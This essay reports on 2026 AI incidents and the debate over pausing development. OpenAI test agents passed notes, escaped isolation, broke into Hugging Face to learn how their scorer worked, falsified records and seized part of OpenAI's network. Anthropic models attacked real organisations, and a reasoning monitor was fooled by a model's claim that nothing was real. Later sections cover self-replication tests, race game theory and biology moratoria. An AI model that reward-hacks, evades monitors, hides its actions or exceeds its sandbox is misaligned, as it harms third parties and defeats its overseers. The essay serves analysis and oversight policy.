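The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skills on computers that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. On 12 May, during earlier training, an agent had left a note for other agents on a server meant for distributing software, and within two weeks agents were using the server to get online. OpenAI missed several chances to stop them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' messages, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

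After the agents' activity crashed the server in early July, OpenAI made a first repair by blocking the weaknesses it had found, and it resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and to leave messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks. They had quickly worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they got them, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly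 to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and the attack gained them nothing.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security team ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The team then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. METR found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July but could not find out why, so it is unclear how much longer the attack would have lasted without intervention.

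OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, when agents were taking over part of its research network. It connected the takeover to the intrusion the next day. In the first hours of its response, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, then began rebuilding the compromised systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the takeover as losing control of "a big chunk" of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. That seems fair, but OpenAI did regain control.

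Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that another agent reached the internet from a training environment in September, and that OpenAI stopped it after two and a half hours. This is a large improvement on the ten weeks between the first note and the alarm of 19 July, but it is still a long time for software that works much faster than people do.

### Anthropic's incidents

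Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but someone had misconfigured them. The earliest incident was in April, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. The office of Rep. Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, pointed out in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents.

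In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a later, more thorough assessment, it concluded that the models had tended to misread evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. One model had stopped its attack when it realised it was on the real internet, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. But when researchers reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

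Anthropic had not seen signs of misbehaviour this severe in testing before release. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also did better, taking a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time in a simulated version of the test, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results apply to the real world, but developers appear to have reduced a known fault from one model to the next without removing it.

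In another incident, which involved no misconfiguration, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Whether a system could copy itself

Correcting a failure becomes much harder if the system can copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. No model tried to do this in the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. The AI Security Institute has tested whether models have the necessary skills, such as renting computers, obtaining a model's weights and keeping a copy running. In its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 types of task.

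In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted, and it thought an attempt in real conditions would be unlikely to succeed. A system has to complete all the steps in succession without anyone stopping it, so being able to do most of them separately isn't enough. With ten steps and a 90% chance at each, it would succeed only about a third of the time, though at least one success becomes more likely if thousands of copies can each try.

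These results predate the agents of July 2026, which broke into other companies' computers and used some of them to launch further attacks. Self-replication may now be easier for the newest systems than it was for those of 2025.

### What people can infer from incidents they survived

The mere fact that people stopped these systems is weak evidence. Suppose one side puts the chance that people would stop agents as capable as those of July at 99%, and the other side, which expects disaster only from much stronger systems, puts it at 95%. Someone undecided between them should move only from 50% to 51% confidence in the first side. How the failures happened and how well the repairs worked are much better evidence.

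Supporters of gradual deployment can fairly say that serious misbehaviour appeared in systems that people could still shut down. The agents did not wait until they were strong enough to win. They attacked a company for no gain and left a long record of their reasoning. OpenAI traces the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. Its researchers had seen this a decade earlier in a program that circled in a boat race collecting points instead of finishing. Anthropic also found more severe forms of faults it already knew about, and no new kinds. This suggests that, so far, the failures of weak systems resemble those of stronger ones.

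Their opponents can reply that a decade's knowledge of reward hacking didn't prevent the attack. They can also point out that the agents weren't trying to escape human control permanently. Some of the agents researched ways to falsify their own records to fool the scorer, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A system hiding its actions from people could use the same techniques, and investigators might then have no reliable record to learn from.

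Repairs can also have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

The most important evidence may be how much time there is to correct a mistake. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest incident it disclosed in July and about seven to find the one from January. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If he is roughly right, a developer that takes seven months to notice a fault might not find it until the system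 is already too strong to contain. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, likewise argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot". The incidents are evidence against the view that dangerous behaviour will arrive without any warning, and against the assumption that developers will act on the warnings they get. Developers could strengthen the case for gradual deployment by showing that they find such faults within hours and that their repairs hold in the next, more capable model. Developers can't learn from these incidents whether a repair would hold in a system that understood the repair and tried to defeat it.

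### Whether a pause can simply be lifted

Short pauses are easy to lift. OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work after halting some training for weeks, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic restarted its tests with new rules for outside testers. Both companies had chosen to pause and wanted to resume, so these examples are little evidence of how easily a moratorium imposed by governments could be lifted.

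Biology has better precedents for undoing a halt. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, agreed on safety rules and lifted most of the restrictions. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it allowed funding again under a new system of review. In both cases scientists were eager to continue, and somebody was responsible for working out the conditions for resuming.

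The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, by contrast, lasted more than fifty years. Regulators imposed it in 1973 because of the noise and set no date for a review. With the largest market closed, few companies had a reason to develop quieter aircraft and argue for repeal. A long halt can therefore leave few people who would campaign to end it. A halt on AI is unlikely to have this effect within a year or two, given how much money companies have invested, but it is more plausible after twenty years.

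Supporters of a moratorium aren't always clear about when it should end. Hunt calls for a pause until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it, but he also describes the aim as a prohibition "for the foreseeable future". A government could lift the pause once those conditions were met, whereas the prohibition has no obvious end.

Even a halt that ends on time can't be fully undone, because people who die waiting for a cure can't benefit from it later. But humanity as a whole could still change its mind, which would be impossible after extinction.

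### Whether progress would be more abrupt afterwards

Bostrom's warning that progress might be dangerously sudden after a pause depends on what work continues during the pause. Suppose governments forbid anything more capable than today's models for five years, but each year researchers find ways to train equally good models with a third of the computation needed the year before, and chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar. After five years, the same budget would pay for the equivalent of about 900 times as much training. Developers could then make all at once the progress they would otherwise have made in yearly steps of about fourfold.

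The possibility of such a jump should trouble supporters of gradual deployment most, because a jump would break the continuity that lets people learn from weaker systems. It matters less to people who think trial and error would fail anyway.

But the figure of 900 is probably too high. Investors pay for AI research and new chips because they expect to sell better models, and many would stop if the law forbade those models. Researchers also need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. If a halt slowed the gains in training methods to about 1.7-fold a year, the square root of their former rate, the jump would be about 60-fold.

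Governments could also end the halt in stages. If they allowed effective computation to triple every six months, developers would take about three years to use up the 900-fold backlog, and testers could examine each new generation of models. But governments would have to keep enforcing limits after many people believed the danger had passed, and any country that lifted its limits all at once would gain a large lead.

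### What a long ban would need for its enforcement

A ban on training advanced AI would at first need only modest powers, because the most capable models require large data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Similarly, international inspectors have monitored civilian nuclear plants for decades without searching people's homes, because enriching uranium takes large, specialised equipment.

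The equipment needed to train a model of a given capability would shrink over time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If each chip manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. But if the computation needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then after four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about three weeks, and after eight years in under seven hours. The trend may not last that long, but if it does, inspectors will eventually have to watch small offices and private computers.

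If the draft's restrictions on research succeed, the equipment needed for advanced AI stays large, so inspectors can leave private computers alone. But governments would have to control what researchers study and publish for as long as the ban lasts. Nobody can withdraw methods already discovered, for the same reason that nobody can recall published weights.

A ban might therefore be easy to lift in its first few years and much harder later, when officials had wide powers and a permanent organisation to use them. Voters may find it harder to abolish an agency that can inspect every computer than to repeal a licensing rule for a handful of companies, particularly if a government has started to use the agency against its critics. Supporters of a halt can reduce this danger by giving the inspection powers a separate expiry date from the ban, so that a government that wants to keep the ban must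 still justify how it enforces it.

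## Whether restraint can hold when others go ahead

Lifting a halt in stages works only if no country breaks away to take the lead. A company that holds back alone has the same problem, because a less careful developer may build the dangerous system instead, and the company will have given up its lead for nothing. People who run AI companies often argue this way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Some people use the argument to excuse what a company does, and others use it to predict what will happen if the company stops.

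### "Someone else will build it"

That someone else would do it anyway is a poor excuse on its own. A getaway driver can't defend himself by pointing out that the gang had another driver ready. But a person might be justified in joining a dangerous project if his presence makes it less dangerous. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who hates chemical and biological weapons but badly needs work. A laboratory offers him a job developing them, and if he refuses, it will hire someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A strict utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do.

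If human survival is at stake, George's wish to avoid taking part in wrongdoing matters less, and a safer outcome could justify taking the job. But George knows who would replace him and how that person would behave, whereas an AI developer has to guess, and may change how everyone else behaves by entering the field.

Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's system 10%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 10%. If it joins and each company is equally likely to finish first, the average risk falls to 7.5%. But if competition makes both companies cut corners, adding three percentage points to each risk, the average is 10.5%. In that case, the careful company has made the world slightly less safe by joining, and has probably brought the danger forward.

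Anthropic's defence is that it improves its rivals, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He also admits that staying ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. The harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are still inadequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company in second place can also improve its rivals, though less strongly, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

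The argument is more accurate as a prediction. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. If only one company paused, others would catch up sooner than in either case. A developer that holds back would therefore lose its lead fairly quickly. But these estimates are based on the assumption that the others carry on exactly as before, which depends partly on what they expect from each other.

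### A race between two developers

In this example, two developers each choose whether to hold back or go ahead. The first number in the table is one developer's gain, and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer goes ahead** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers do best if both hold back. But a developer that expects its rival to go ahead should go ahead too, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Two developers that both want restraint may therefore still race if each expects the other to go ahead.

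How much trust they need depends on the payoffs. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*q* and going ahead is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so the developer should hold back when *q* is above 50%. If it fears being overtaken enough to value that outcome at −5 instead of 0, *q* has to be above 86%. More rivals make the problem worse. If a single defector would spoil the arrangement, and each of nine rivals is 90% likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all nine do so is 39%.

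Inspections help in this game because they give each side a reason to trust the other. Inspections alone don't help if a developer gains more by racing alone than by sharing in the restraint. If the 3s in the table were 5s, going ahead would be better whatever the rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the developers would need penalties or a share in each other's success to escape it. According to Tan, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) can change from a prisoner's dilemma into the first kind of game when the harm from a misaligned system is greater than the advantage of being first.

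OpenAI describes its position as a problem of trust. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it wants to use for shared limits, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. Publishing them would give rivals some of the information they need, but it might also show them how fast they must progress to keep up.

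### The "suicide region"

Tan's own model is bleaker. The first of two players to launch AGI takes all or nearly all of the prize, but both suffer the same disaster if the system turns out to be misaligned.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, a launch costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. The first to launch has an expected payoff of (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) − 1 = −13. A player who lets the other launch has an expected payoff of −0.2 × 100 = −20. Both players would do better if neither launched, but a player who expects the other to launch loses less by going first.

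In general, let *V* be the prize, *I* the cost of launching, *π* the chance that the system is safe and *D* the cost of a disaster to each player. If the loser gets nothing, launching first is better than following when

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* > −(1 − *π*)*D*

The term for the disaster appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *V* > *I*/*π*. Launching is worth doing for its own sake only when *V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In the example, the region runs from 1.25 to about 26. If the disaster were ten times worse, the region would run from 1.25 to about 251. A worse disaster therefore discourages no one from launching and only widens the range in which they launch at a loss. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive.

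This result assumes that if one player holds back, the other will launch. Tan leaves out the case in which neither launches and both get 0, which is much better than −13. If the rival of a player who holds back launches with probability *r*, holding back is worth −20*r* and is the better choice whenever *r* is below 65%. If the disaster were ten times worse, that threshold would rise to 96.5%. So the size of the disaster does discourage racing unless each player is certain that the other will launch anyway. Tan defends that assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way. Even then, a rival who launches later has had more time for safety research, which makes disaster less likely in Tan's model.

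Another of Tan's results is more troubling because it applies to people with good intentions. If a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to launch first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals *D*, the loss from a disaster, multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If the loss is 100 and the chances are 85% and 80%, the premium is 5, and a larger loss would raise it. Those who fear AI most may therefore race hardest if each believes it is the most careful, and they can't all be right. Tan cites Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk as having justified their work this way.

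Tan suggests two remedies, liability for unsafe launches and sharing the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the prize to close the suicide region completely, leaving the winner with little more than the loser. The liability would have to be twice *D*. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, but the prospect of paying for smaller disasters might still make its managers more careful. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough on its own.

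### Three halts in biology

Biologists have stopped dangerous work several times when others could have gone ahead. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other inserted DNA from animal tumour viruses. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique and had a lot to gain from using it, signed the request. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

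The halt lasted about seven months. At Asilomar in February 1975, about 140 participants agreed to replace it with containment rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, and to keep deferring the riskiest ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these rules in June 1976, and began to relax them within three years as evidence of safety accumulated. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, though companies generally followed them.

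The restraint came under strain once teams were competing to produce insulin. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material and started again with a permitted one. The next year the start-up Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, beat a Harvard group to producing human insulin. The guidelines restricted Genentech's synthetic DNA much less than the natural human DNA used by the Harvard group, which had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England. This uneven restriction helped decide who won, although nobody was hurt and patients got their insulin.

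A secret rival was a more serious problem. In the early 1970s the Soviet government signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then set up Biopreparat, a large covert programme that later used genetic engineering to develop such weapons. Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, but the agreement reached there could not restrain a government that wanted to hide its work. It worked among scientists who published their results and could watch each other.

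The American pause on funding for some virus research was longer and narrower, running from October 2014 until a review system replaced it in December 2017. It covered gain-of-function experiments that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The government acted after safety lapses at federal laboratories and a long dispute over experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The pause stopped about twenty projects, roughly half of which the NIH later exempted. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue. In 2016 the NIH decided that an American-funded project making hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside the pause, because it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous. A pause of this kind covers only research that officials expect to be dangerous, which is a weakness when the research is meant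 to find out how dangerous something is.

The most recent case is mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural predators. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to support the work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. The halt has no end date. Researchers have given up little so far, because a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and chemists can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Two years of restraint is a weak test of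 whether the halt can hold, because nobody could yet build a mirror bacterium.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Mirror life | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who stopped** | Researchers worldwide, at their colleagues' request | Laboratories with US federal funding | Researchers working towards mirror cells | Single companies |
| **How long** | Seven months | Three years and two months | Two years so far | Eleven days to about four months |
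| **What ended it** | Containment rules | Case-by-case review | Nothing yet | The company's own decision |
| **What it cost** | Some delayed experiments | About twenty projects, half of them exempted | Very little | Revenue and part of a lead |
| **Number of actors** | A small field | A few dozen laboratories | A few groups | A handful of leading companies, with others months behind |
| **Commercial value** | Little in 1974 | Almost none | None for years | Enormous |
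| **Ease of checking** | Researchers published and knew each other | Easy for federal grants | Fairly easy while the field is small | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |

AI compares quite well with the biology of 1974 in the number of actors, but the differences in money are much larger. The biologists mostly risked losing priority for a discovery. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most of any company in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

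Limits on AI could become easier to verify than limits on gene splicing were, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory that fits in a room. Scher and colleagues propose finding AI chips through supply records, electricity use and intelligence work, then having inspectors confirm what the chips are used for. Governments have so far built almost none of this system.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

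Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the developer's reasoning from the payoff table. Anthropic is honest about the incentives, but a promise that lapses when rivals are close offers no protection when people most need it.

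The companies then held back more than the change suggested they would.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in August, and longer for its largest run |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Eleven days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
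| Anthropic | Using each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety in August. The September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired these before resuming training. The pause therefore served its purpose, because OpenAI learned something specific in those eleven days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not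 tell the public until 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

Amodei's September essay gave a general reason for slowing down. Today's models can deceive and carry out attacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the alignment of the weak models of that time was, he writes, like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". His reasoning fits the economic argument for waiting, but it also suits his company, which spent those three years building the models.

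He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Employees of leading AI companies also applied pressure by signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They have some power because the companies compete fiercely for them.

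The November commitments are small compared with these aims. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had in September compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. He now thinks that 85 would have been more accurate and that the driver needs to stop.

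Some arithmetic supports him. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days total twelve weeks, but researchers would keep working during each wait, without the newest model's help. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If researchers work at half speed during the waits, each wait delays progress by one week, for a total of six weeks. Even six waits of 90 days would delay progress by only about nine months, less than the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. The delay would be longer if later models sped up research much more than twofold.

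Delaying the next model is a more substantial step. Anthropic says it used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety and security teams, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. But smaller experiments continue, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software engineer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post adds that Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk, before presenting it as a safety measure. The blogger accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement to investors would be illegal. Outside evaluators could settle such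 doubts if the company let them confirm the dates and publish their findings. But outside evaluation also has limits. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards in production, but the two groups had not verified this by late October.

These companies lost something by holding back. OpenAI spoke of a "real competitive cost" from its September pause. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. But both companies kept selling their existing products, and Anthropic's shares rose by 7 or 8% on the morning it publicised the delay, though index funds were also about to buy them.

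This record is hard to reconcile with the prediction that nobody will ever hold back. Both leading companies slowed down after a disaster that did fairly little damage, although Tan expected that disasters short of extinction would not deter anyone. But the record is weak evidence for longer restraint, because no pause in training lasted long enough for a competitor to overtake the company that paused, and each company could resume when it liked.

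### Governments and the pace of AI

Companies can't easily agree among themselves to go slower. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is one obstacle, since it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. OpenAI, quoted in Mint, wants shared standards so that more careful developers are not put at "a competitive disadvantage".

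The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is a partial step toward shared restraint. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord may make the companies' safety practices easier to compare, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI or give any of them reason to believe the others will slow down.

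Amodei now says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift after the midterm elections. States have led so far, and politicians disagree about whether a federal law should override theirs. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. A federal law would change the incentives for American companies, because each would know that the others faced the same penalties, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

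Supporters of a fast pace therefore raise competition with China again. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as restricting its access to chips. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while negotiating over safety. These two aims conflict somewhat, because the Chinese government may suspect that a country trying to hold it back wants a safety agreement for the same purpose. But a lead protected by export controls would let American companies spend longer on safety.

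The two governments have at least started talking. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them.

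Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had not said whether the incident channel was working yet. The two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen that month and again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. A working channel could prevent one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. If both sides reported honestly, it could also build some of the trust that a later agreement would need. But the announced plans do not restrict what either country may build.
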